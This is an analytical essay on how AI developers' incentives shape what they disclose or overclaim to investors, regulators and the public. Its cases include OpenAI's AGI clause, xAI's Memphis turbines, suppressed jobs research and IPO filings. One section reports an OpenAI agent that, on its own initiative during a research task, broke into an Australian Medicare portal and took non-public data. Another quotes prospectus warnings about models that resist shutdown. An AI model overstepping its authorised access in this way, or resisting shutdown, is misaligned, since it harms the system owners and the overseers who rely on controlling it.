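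The change removed OpenAI's main contractual reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft's main reason to resist. When people claimed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the payments between the companies no longer depended on whether the claim was true. OpenAI still has reasons to claim or deny AGI, but they now come from investors, regulators and the public.

OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force. It may not have reached AGI, it may have reached it but feared a break with Microsoft, or the profit test may have made a declaration pointless. The first explanation is the simplest, because none of OpenAI's models before April 2026 clearly outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

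### Amazon's $35 billion

The closest parallel in another AI contract may be Amazon's investment in OpenAI, announced in February 2026. OpenAI said Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion when "certain conditions" were met. The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* had reported that the second payment could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public.

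The official filings confirmed only part of this. GeekWire found that Amazon would have to invest the rest after either a public share offering or a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition Amazon had blacked out. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this to mean that the event wasn't AGI. But his remark doesn't quite rule out AGI, because a contract could pay OpenAI for reaching AGI without ending at that point.

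If the hidden event was AGI, the Amazon contract gave OpenAI a reason to claim it had reached AGI, as the early Microsoft deal had. Amazon would have paid OpenAI, whereas Microsoft would have lost its rights. Amazon would have had a reason to dispute a doubtful claim, but it might have been happy to pay if the breakthrough made OpenAI's shares more valuable.

Amazon had completed the investment by the end of July, although OpenAI hadn't gone public. Amazon gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The filings also allowed Amazon to buy the remaining shares at any time, so the purchase doesn't imply that OpenAI had met the hidden condition. No other major developer is publicly known to have a contract that depends on AGI, but such contracts are usually confidential, and the public learned of the $100 billion definition only through leaked documents.

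## Does fear of political backlash make developers say less?

The AGI clause gave OpenAI and Microsoft specific rights to gain or lose, but a developer can't look up which statement will set off a political backlash or how much harm it will do. Developers might fear new regulation, anger over lost jobs, local opposition to data centres, or government investigation and control. Some may respond by saying less in general, much as Watts and Zimmerman's political cost hypothesis predicts that large firms will report lower profits.

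| Fear | What a developer would play down | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| New regulation | Dangerous capabilities and how soon they will arrive | Lawmakers and regulators |
| Anger over jobs | How much work AI can replace, and how many jobs it has already cost | Workers, voters and politicians |
| Local opposition | A data centre's owner, size, pollution, and use of power and water | Residents, councils and permit officials |
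| Investigation or control | Incidents, weak safeguards and abilities that could serve as weapons | Investigators, prosecutors and security agencies |

Much of this concerns AI's effects, which a developer can hide without understating its capabilities or compute. For example, a company could tell investors that its model does the work of ten accountants but decline to publish its estimate of how many accountants will lose their jobs.

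### Fear of regulation

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" inside the company on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. If he was right, lawmakers might have underestimated OpenAI's capabilities because they never saw research that could have shown them how far the technology had come. But his claim is hard to test, because outsiders can't count papers that researchers abandoned or never wrote.

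A developer that fears regulation can also fight it openly. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a leading backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that sees most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation. Yet OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 and told an Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI security incidents. A company that expects to be regulated regardless of what it discloses has less to gain from hiding dangers and may do better by helping to shape the rules.

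### OpenAI's research on jobs

In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. According to eWeek's summary of the story, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), economics researcher Tom Cunningham had left that September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team had left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI preferred to publicise good news, such as a finding that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

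OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for limiting political damage. That reporting line gave Lehane an opportunity to influence what the economists published, but it isn't evidence that he did.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that he didn't want to avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI, as the leading company in the field, had to "take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that OpenAI should publish bad news along with proposals for dealing with it, or that it should hold the news back until it had such proposals.

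Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a particular study that OpenAI blocked. An earlier departure also suggests that the company may have been cautious about publishing in general, rather than about bad news in particular. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, left in 2024 and wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, with people reviewing its work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him.

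But if OpenAI did choose studies by their conclusions, it could have misled people without publishing anything false. Suppose a team completes five studies that find job losses and five that find job gains. If the company releases all five that find gains but only one that finds losses, readers will see six accurate studies and think the evidence strongly favors gains, when it is evenly split.

OpenAI has since published *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study that Morningstar covered in April 2026. In it, the company's economists put 18% of American jobs at "relatively higher risk" of elimination in the near term, but considered reorganisation or expansion more likely than outright losses even for these jobs. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so 18% is roughly 29 million, and the study would have been less reassuring if it had led with that number. It also warns against "understating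 long-run impact".

These publications show that OpenAI's economists can discuss job losses in public, but they don't refute WIRED's account, since a company accused of hiding bad news has a reason to publish some. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs among the research team's subjects. It also claims that AI already does economically valuable work at least as well as trained professionals, which is hardly an attempt to understate capability. If OpenAI played anything down, it was the effect of that capability on workers. Its mild near-term forecast could also be sincere, because employers may take years to reorganise around a new technology.

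### Secret data centres

In November 2025, a resident of Shreveport, Louisiana, asked her mayor and state legislators about a rumoured data centre. None of them gave her an answer, and all had signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Type Investigations (2026). Critics told Spotlight PA (2026) that such agreements make officials accountable to a company instead of to voters.

Local officials commonly sign NDAs about data-centre projects. Wisconsin Watch found that they had done so for four of seven major projects in the state. In the other three places, officials kept secrets without an NDA. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* reports NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre, though the institute is campaigning against them.

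Developers have good reason to fear local opposition. Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers* recounts that the public in Tucson, Arizona, didn't know at first that a proposed data centre called Project Blue belonged to Amazon Web Services. The city council later shelved the project. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that at least 15 states have considered restricting or pausing new data centres. About half of those proposals failed, and Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium, but in July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large new data centres. The same article cites an estimate that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt of power. At that rate, if opponents delayed a 500-megawatt site by a year, its owner would lose $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue.

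But a buyer would often want secrecy even if every neighbour welcomed the project. A landowner who knows that a rich technology company needs a particular field can hold out for a higher price. According to Quartz (2026), developers commonly buy through shell companies, whose names don't reveal the real owner. One such anonymous buyer offered a landowner 35 times what the land had cost in 1988. Rivals might also compete for a site with a good power connection if they learned of it early. Wisconsin Watch acknowledges that officials often keep ordinary building projects quiet at the planning stage too.

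This secrecy mostly hides a data centre's owner and its effects on the neighbourhood. It can also lead outsiders to underestimate how much computing power a developer will soon have. If researchers know of three 300-megawatt sites but not a fourth of the same size, their total is 25% too low. The error may not last long, because a company usually has to reveal a project before building it. Researchers also can't infer much about a particular model's training compute from the total, since the owner may use the same chips to serve customers or rent them out.

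### How many turbines did xAI have?

Elon Musk's company xAI announced in June 2024 that it would build a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. NPR (2024) reported that several city council members heard about it only the night before or the day of the announcement. The company powered the site partly with gas turbines, without first applying for a permit. Officials said an exemption allowed the turbines to run without one for up to 364 days, and xAI said they complied with all applicable laws, according to Sainz's *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis* (2025).

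In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. That April, an environmental group photographed 35 at the site from the air, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The group now represents the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, in a lawsuit against xAI, so it has a stake, but its photographs are strong evidence.

Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, responded after talking to xAI, telling the local television station WREG, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on." The Law Center then flew over again with a thermal camera. The images showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat, according to a Guardian article held by the AI Incident Database.

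The mayor's number was therefore too low by the time of the second flight, but the images don't show why. xAI may have misled him, he may have confused the turbines that were running with those in the permit application, or the company may have switched on more turbines after he spoke. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* later said that about half of the operating turbines would keep running. That fits the thermal images better than it fits the mayor's claim, because half of 15 would be only seven or eight turbines, and xAI was seeking permission for 15.

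The accusation that xAI gave a false count is weaker for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. In January 2026, the company said it was running 27 turbines for the site. Most of the site's turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Reuters later counted 59, and The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* presented this as contradicting xAI's figure. By July, the state regulator counted 69 in Southaven. But Scientific American reports that 42 of these were added in 2026, which leaves 27 at the start of the year. xAI's January figure was therefore probably correct, and the public underestimated the fleet because the company didn't update the figure.

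The regulator knew more than the public. Reuters got its count from correspondence between Mississippi officials and xAI's consultants, which it obtained through a public records request. xAI seems to have stayed silent towards residents rather than given the authorities a false report.

The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines is partly about how to count them. A site needs a federal permit if it could emit more than 100 short tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Reuters estimated that 30 of the turbines could emit close to 2,500 short tons, or about 83 each, so any two counted together would exceed the threshold that one alone would not. The NAACP says the turbines form one stationary power plant, while xAI says they are mobile units that don't need permits. AI developers can argue similarly about whether to add the compute used for synthetic data to the main training run.

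In October 2026, a federal judge rejected xAI's argument and let the case proceed, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle whether xAI broke the law, and Mississippi's regulator says the turbines comply with state rules.

An estimate of Colossus 2's computing power in July based on the January count of 27 turbines would have been far too low. That many turbines of average size would supply only about 695 megawatts, whereas the Southaven plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts by July. But Musk himself was publicly saying that the data centre would have around 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of the year. SpaceX also told prospective shareholders that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at the two Memphis sites. If residents got too low an estimate,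 it was of the turbines and their pollution, while information about compute was public in Musk's posts and a stock-market filing.

Haste may explain much of xAI's behaviour. The company wanted electricity sooner than the grid could supply it, and portable turbines could provide it in time. A company in a hurry may neglect to update its neighbours even if it isn't afraid of them, though fear of delay would also give it a reason to keep quiet.

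### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using emails and text messages the government released in November.

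OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs. The company told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. It explained that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password.

Anyone who read this notice learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model that could find and exploit a flaw in a government website without anyone asking it to. A developer can't describe such a break-in in useful detail without disclosing what its model can do. Australian officials therefore lacked evidence of the model's hacking ability until the email arrived.

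OpenAI probably didn't wait in order to hide that ability. The Hugging Face attack and the company's warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability were already public. The Medicare email was more damaging as evidence that OpenAI couldn't control its agents. If the company was concealing anything, embarrassment and fear of legal trouble are better explanations.

Kwon gave innocent reasons at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney in October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the matter as technical and so wanted to contact technical people. This would explain why they wrote to a security inbox instead of a minister. It is a less convincing excuse for the delay,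 and Kwon conceded that the company should have spoken sooner.

He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. OpenAI could have said nothing and probably escaped detection, which is good evidence that it didn't intend to hide the break-in forever.

The Australian government was also slow and cautious. Its staff took nine days after the email to inform the prime minister's office. Meanwhile, the official in charge of the agency's cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". OpenAI was therefore not solely responsible for the public's ignorance during that period.

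OpenAI had reason to expect a hostile reaction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported an August survey, taken before Australians knew about the break-in, in which 44% saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in disclosing the break-in, and the affair strengthened his government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI then reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. Fear of backlash can therefore push a developer to disclose once it believes that outsiders will find out anyway or that a delay will make the backlash worse.

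Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases. Outsiders can't easily check that, because the company holds the transcripts.

### Why look powerful to the government?

American developers also face official scrutiny. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy, wrote to Musk in July 2026 that the turbines created a "massive health risk". This scrutiny gives developers a reason to play down incidents and pollution.

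But the federal government has also tried to protect a developer because of what its model can do. In June, the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss the NAACP's suit against xAI, calling the company's data centre a matter of "paramount national security". A Pentagon official swore that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The judge allowed the government to join the case but refused to dismiss it, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

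The department would have struggled to make this argument for a mediocre chatbot. A developer that wants federal protection or a defence contract therefore has a reason to emphasise its capabilities to federal officials, even while it tells local residents as little as possible about a power plant. But if it fears government control of dangerous models, it has a reason to play down those capabilities.

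### The price of a warning

AI companies do not always hide alarming information to avoid a backlash. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. In 2026 he called for slower AI development, and staff at many firms signed an open letter. Anthropic published its finding that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI declared Astra's hacking ability Critical and shelved its successor, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents.

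Critics reply that warnings can serve a company's interests. David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer might welcome expensive rules because its smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. Compliance costs of €4 million are 10% of annual sales for a company that sells €40 million, but less than 0.01% for one that sells €50 billion.

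The charge that developers lobby for regulation to crush smaller rivals fits some rules better than others. The EU's duties have no revenue condition, so they could well burden a small rival more. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois spare most start-ups their costly duties, so lobbying for such laws would be a poor way to crush them. Warnings can also attract customers, which can give a company a selfish reason to issue them even when they are true.

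Sacks's attack on Anthropic shows that developers can also face political backlash for speaking up, whether or not he was right about the company's motives. Under an administration that is enthusiastic about AI, a developer may keep quiet about job losses or dangerous capabilities to avoid being called a fearmonger rather than to avoid regulation. Anthropic kept issuing warnings despite that risk, but a company that depended more on the administration's goodwill might stay quiet.

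### How much of the silence is fear?

Comparing what one company tells different audiences is more revealing than counting public warnings, which can't settle the question because almost nobody can see the studies that companies chose not to release. Musk advertised his chips while residents had to count turbines from the air, and OpenAI's economists praised AI's abilities while forecasting limited disruption. These comparisons suggest that fear of backlash affects what developers say about AI's consequences much more than what they say about its capabilities.

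Fear of political backlash is most convincing as an explanation for secrecy about data centres, because opponents can cause expensive delays, though land prices and competition would produce some secrecy anyway. Fear may also explain part of OpenAI's caution about research on jobs. It is a poor explanation for the lack of compute figures, since OpenAI was already withholding them before any law had a compute threshold, and xAI has talked freely about its hardware during a political fight over its power supply. Showing that fear led a developer to understate a capability would take evidence such as an internal test result and a message telling staff to withhold it for political reasons. The evidence in these disputes is much weaker.

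## How strong is the opposite pull, to overclaim for investors?

A developer that keeps quiet about job losses or gas turbines still has to persuade investors to fund its next model, and they will invest more if they expect it to be powerful. The investment it would lose by seeming less capable is the last term of the pay-off condition, the value lost with other audiences. For the largest developers, this loss can be far bigger than the cost of obeying any of the AI laws.

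### What investors are paying for

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it went public in late 2026. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so buyers paid about 22 times annual revenue. If revenue never grew and a fifth of it became profit, they would need about 110 years to earn their money back. They evidently expect a lot of growth, and much of it would have to come from models that Anthropic hasn't built yet.

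OpenAI's figures are less certain because it is still private. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relies on CNBC's unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI raised $15 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The company had reportedly hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
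| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion at the offer price; $1.75 trillion after a day's trading | $1.25 trillion (unnamed sources) |
| Latest money raised | $81.3 billion | $15 billion (unnamed sources) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | $10 billion (unnamed sources) |
| Stock-market listing | Trading on the Nasdaq | Confidential draft filed; listing expected in 2027 |

OpenAI depends heavily on outside money. By the measure it gives investors, it lost about $1.09 in the third quarter for every dollar it earned, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Anthropic needed cash less urgently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion. But it has also committed to spending about $900 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due by 2030, according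 to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

At these valuations, a claim that persuaded investors to value Anthropic 1% higher would be worth $15 billion to its shareholders. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with $68 billion in turnover is about $2 billion.

Claims about capability also help with recruitment, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares. Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires. An engineer with two offers of $2 million in shares will prefer the company whose next model looks stronger. Companies that supply computing power are also betting on future models. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and Amazon will collect all of it only if Anthropic's future models earn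 enough to pay. Some of these suppliers also own Anthropic shares, which may make them less sceptical of its claims.

Customers are harder to impress for long with inflated claims, since they can try the model. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from over 140% to about 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

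### The $20 billion gap in OpenAI's revenue

In September, several outlets reported that OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of $70 billion a year, but the rate was about $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traces the difference to accounting. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

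It isn't clear who restated the figure. Mills writes that it was based on information shared with investors. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports instead that investors took an August estimate of $40 billion and added 70% growth. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

Revenue is neither a capability nor compute, so this wasn't an overclaim in the sense used here. But it happened in much the same way as a dispute over training compute. Two honest definitions gave different totals, and the total that suited a company raising money reached the headlines. Even the $50 billion is projected from the rate at the end of September. OpenAI's revenue for the whole quarter, multiplied by four, is $40 billion.

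### Erdős problems, a set of games and an enzyme

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand open questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks them. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers, some of them decades old, that already contained solutions.

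TechCrunch reported that Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, conceded that the model had only found solutions in existing literature, but argued that this was valuable because such papers are hard to find. A tool that finds a forgotten proof can indeed save a mathematician months, but proving something new is a different and harder ability, and Weil's readers would have credited GPT-5 with it. The correction concerns what GPT-5 did in 2025 and isn't evidence about the mathematical ability of later models.

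The dispute over GPT-6 Astra involved two accurate scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and people can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, on the day Astra launched in September 2026. The scores differed because they came from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and the game. The 99.9% came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game, and the 62.7% came from a standard harness that works the same way for every developer's model.

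OpenAI's launch announcement claimed that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning the test has become too easy to measure further progress. That is true when Astra runs with OpenAI's harness, but with the standard harness it failed more than a third of the test. The Next Web attributed OpenAI's score to the harness rather than the model in its headline. The foundation published both scores at the same time, so OpenAI did not have to respond to a later correction.

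The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival's model, because the rival's model didn't have OpenAI's features. An investor who saw only the 99.9% score would therefore overestimate Astra's lead. But 99.9% is the right score for judging what Astra can do with good tools, so a regulator who saw only 62.7% would underestimate Astra.

Some people took the 99.9% score as a sign that Astra was AGI. The foundation said it wasn't claiming this, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, disputed the idea in the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Learning an unfamiliar game quickly probably counts towards meeting the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system could run a warehouse or handle a lawsuit.

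Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed much less than the announcement suggested. Reuters reported that Claude had "helped", which is compatible with the group's account, but a reader could easily have assumed that the model started from nothing. Settling how much Claude contributed would require comparing what the researchers told it with what it produced.

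In each case, the people who challenged or qualified the claim had relevant knowledge and a reason to speak. Bloom maintained the list, the foundation owned the test, and the Copenhagen scientists wanted credit for their work. Rivals also like to correct each other, as when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the Erdős post "embarrassing". An understatement rarely deprives anyone else of credit or a ranking, so fewer people have a reason to expose it. A count of known cases would therefore exaggerate how much more common overclaims are.

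### What American securities law punishes

A false claim about AI can be securities fraud if it helps to sell shares. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead because they leave something out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers private companies like OpenAI as well as listed ones. Whoever brings the case has to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

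The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, has brought several cases over false AI claims:

- In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay $400,000 between them. The SEC said Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in machine learning that it hadn't built.
- In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders, although most orders needed human help. It paid no fine.
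- In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed the purchases, when contractors did it by hand.

These cases were fairly simple because either the technology didn't exist or people were doing its job. In the Astra dispute, by contrast, the model really did score 99.9% and the full results were public. A court might also dismiss a vaguer boast, such as calling a model the smartest in the world, as "puffery", a sales pitch that no reasonable investor relies on. Securities law therefore works much better against invented capabilities than against flattering test results.

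It also does little about silence. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a pure omission doesn't breach the half-truth part of Rule 10b-5, so a developer that never mentions its training compute is normally safe from such a claim. If the developer said it had matched a rival with a tenth of the compute, without mentioning that it had used a large teacher model, investors could argue this was a half-truth. DeepSeek's cost figure was a similar boast, though DeepSeek disclosed that it was partial.

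### What changes when a company sells shares to the public

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and announced the public version on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI confirmed in June that it had also submitted a confidential draft, but said it hadn't decided when to list (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). By November it had put off any listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

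Liability is stricter for a prospectus than for a post on social media. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, included a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated properly, so they have a reason to question the company's claims. Listed companies get some legal protection for forecasts that come with adequate warnings, but this doesn't cover initial public offerings.

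If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $63 because one of its claims turned out to be false, buyers could seek $20 a share, or $19.6 billion across all 980 million shares. That is an upper limit, since many holders would have sold earlier or wouldn't sue, but it is nearly ten times the maximum EU fine.

SEC staff also read drafts and can ask a company to substantiate its claims, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that the SEC hasn't judged the document's accuracy, but the staff's review can still bring out information. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version, then reported $895.4 billion of them on 2 November. Some people also accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter revenue, which the October version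 left out. The November amendment included it, and the accounts probably just weren't ready 26 days after the quarter ended.

The duty to disclose risks works against the usual incentive to play down dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 main pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that "resist shutdown". The first risk factor begins "Our models have in the past behaved" in harmful ways. This wording matters legally because American courts have held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened.

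But companies can easily warn investors about everything, and a long list of risks doesn't show which ones are likely. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a very wide range of risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing, treating control of AI as a routine business matter so that it looks like a normal company. Both can be right, since a company can mention every risk and make them all sound manageable. Anthropic also commits itself to very little about what a particular Claude model can do now when it describes what AI might do.

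The prospectus also shows how a word can mislead without its definition. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Anthropic's amended prospectus uses the two terms interchangeably, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*. An investor who missed that definition might think Anthropic was claiming to have built a machine far cleverer than any human.

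The pressure to impress investors continues after a company lists, because its share price changes daily. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised on the first day of trading that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Yet Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did. Investors may have bought shares with that understanding.

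### Gigawatts for investors, no FLOP for anyone else

Developers that won't state the compute used for a single model talk freely about their total capacity, which they measure by the power their chips consume. Anthropic disclosed nothing about compute in the 2025 transparency index, but in a funding announcement published by the investor GIC, it listed agreements for up to five gigawatts with Amazon and five more with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. According to *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*, a report from the minor outlet Blockport, OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, compared with Anthropic's 1.4, and expected to have 30 by 2030.

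Readers can infer little from these figures about the compute used for any one model, because a developer could describe its data centres to investors in the same words whether it trained the model on 3% of its chips or on half of them. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, one gigawatt runs roughly 700,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Training a model on 3% of the chips for that long would take 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold, while training it on half would take 1.2 × 10^27, twelve times the threshold.

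A developer gives up little by disclosing its computing capacity but not the compute used to train each model. Disclosing capacity shows investors that it can train large models and serve many customers, and suppliers often announce the deals anyway. Disclosing training compute would reveal to rivals how the developer built a particular model, and might show a regulator which rules apply. By disclosing only capacity, the developer impresses investors and leaves outsiders unable to calculate the number that the laws depend on, without making a false statement to anyone.

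### Which pull wins?

The table gives the direction we would expect a developer's statements to lean based only on its incentives. It doesn't show that any developer acted on those incentives.

| Quantity | To investors and customers | To regulators | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Either way: a high figure shows scale, a low one efficiency | Low if just over a threshold; otherwise little bias | Silence, mainly to keep it from rivals |
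| Total computing capacity | High, because it promises larger models and more sales | Low if the chips are restricted; otherwise little bias | Low near a planned data centre, high elsewhere |
| Benchmark scores | High, because they sell the product | Low if the developer wants its model out of the EU's systemic-risk class | High, because the press compares them |
| Dangerous capabilities | Low for weapons; high for hacking, which also suggests skill at coding | Low, because a finding can require safeguards or a delay | Unclear: a warning can alarm people or serve as advertising |
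| Automation of research | High, because it promises faster progress | Low, because it may bring scrutiny or trigger a safety framework | Unclear: it impresses some people and frightens others |
| AGI | High, but as something close and not yet here | Low, because it invites government control | High when recruiting or raising money, low during a backlash |

For general capability, the pull to overclaim is much stronger than the pull to understate. If OpenAI publicly called its best model mediocre to escape the EU's duties, and investors cut their valuation of the company by only 1%, its shareholders would lose $12.5 billion. No plausible saving on safety tests comes near that. A leading developer's public statements are therefore more likely to overstate its models' general capability than to understate it.

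The incentive to understate can still be stronger where investors don't see the statement, as with confidential filings to the European Commission, or don't care about it, as with tests for weapons risk. A small company just over a threshold may also have no well-known valuation to protect.

The two pulls conflict most directly over automated research. Mint reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Mowshowitz describes the prospectus's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Yet by early October Anthropic hadn't declared that any model had reached its safety framework's threshold for automated research, which can be met if AI doubles the normal rate of progress.

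Both claims can be true. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and becomes 45 times faster while everything else stays the same, the project still takes about 61% as long as before. Progress is then about 1.6 times as fast, which is less than double. The real gain could be smaller, because producing more code isn't the same as coding faster. Anthropic can accurately give investors the 45-fold figure and its safety reviewers the 1.6-fold figure, and the two groups will come away with very different ideas of how close the company is to automating its own research.

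## How much should an outsider believe a developer's statement?

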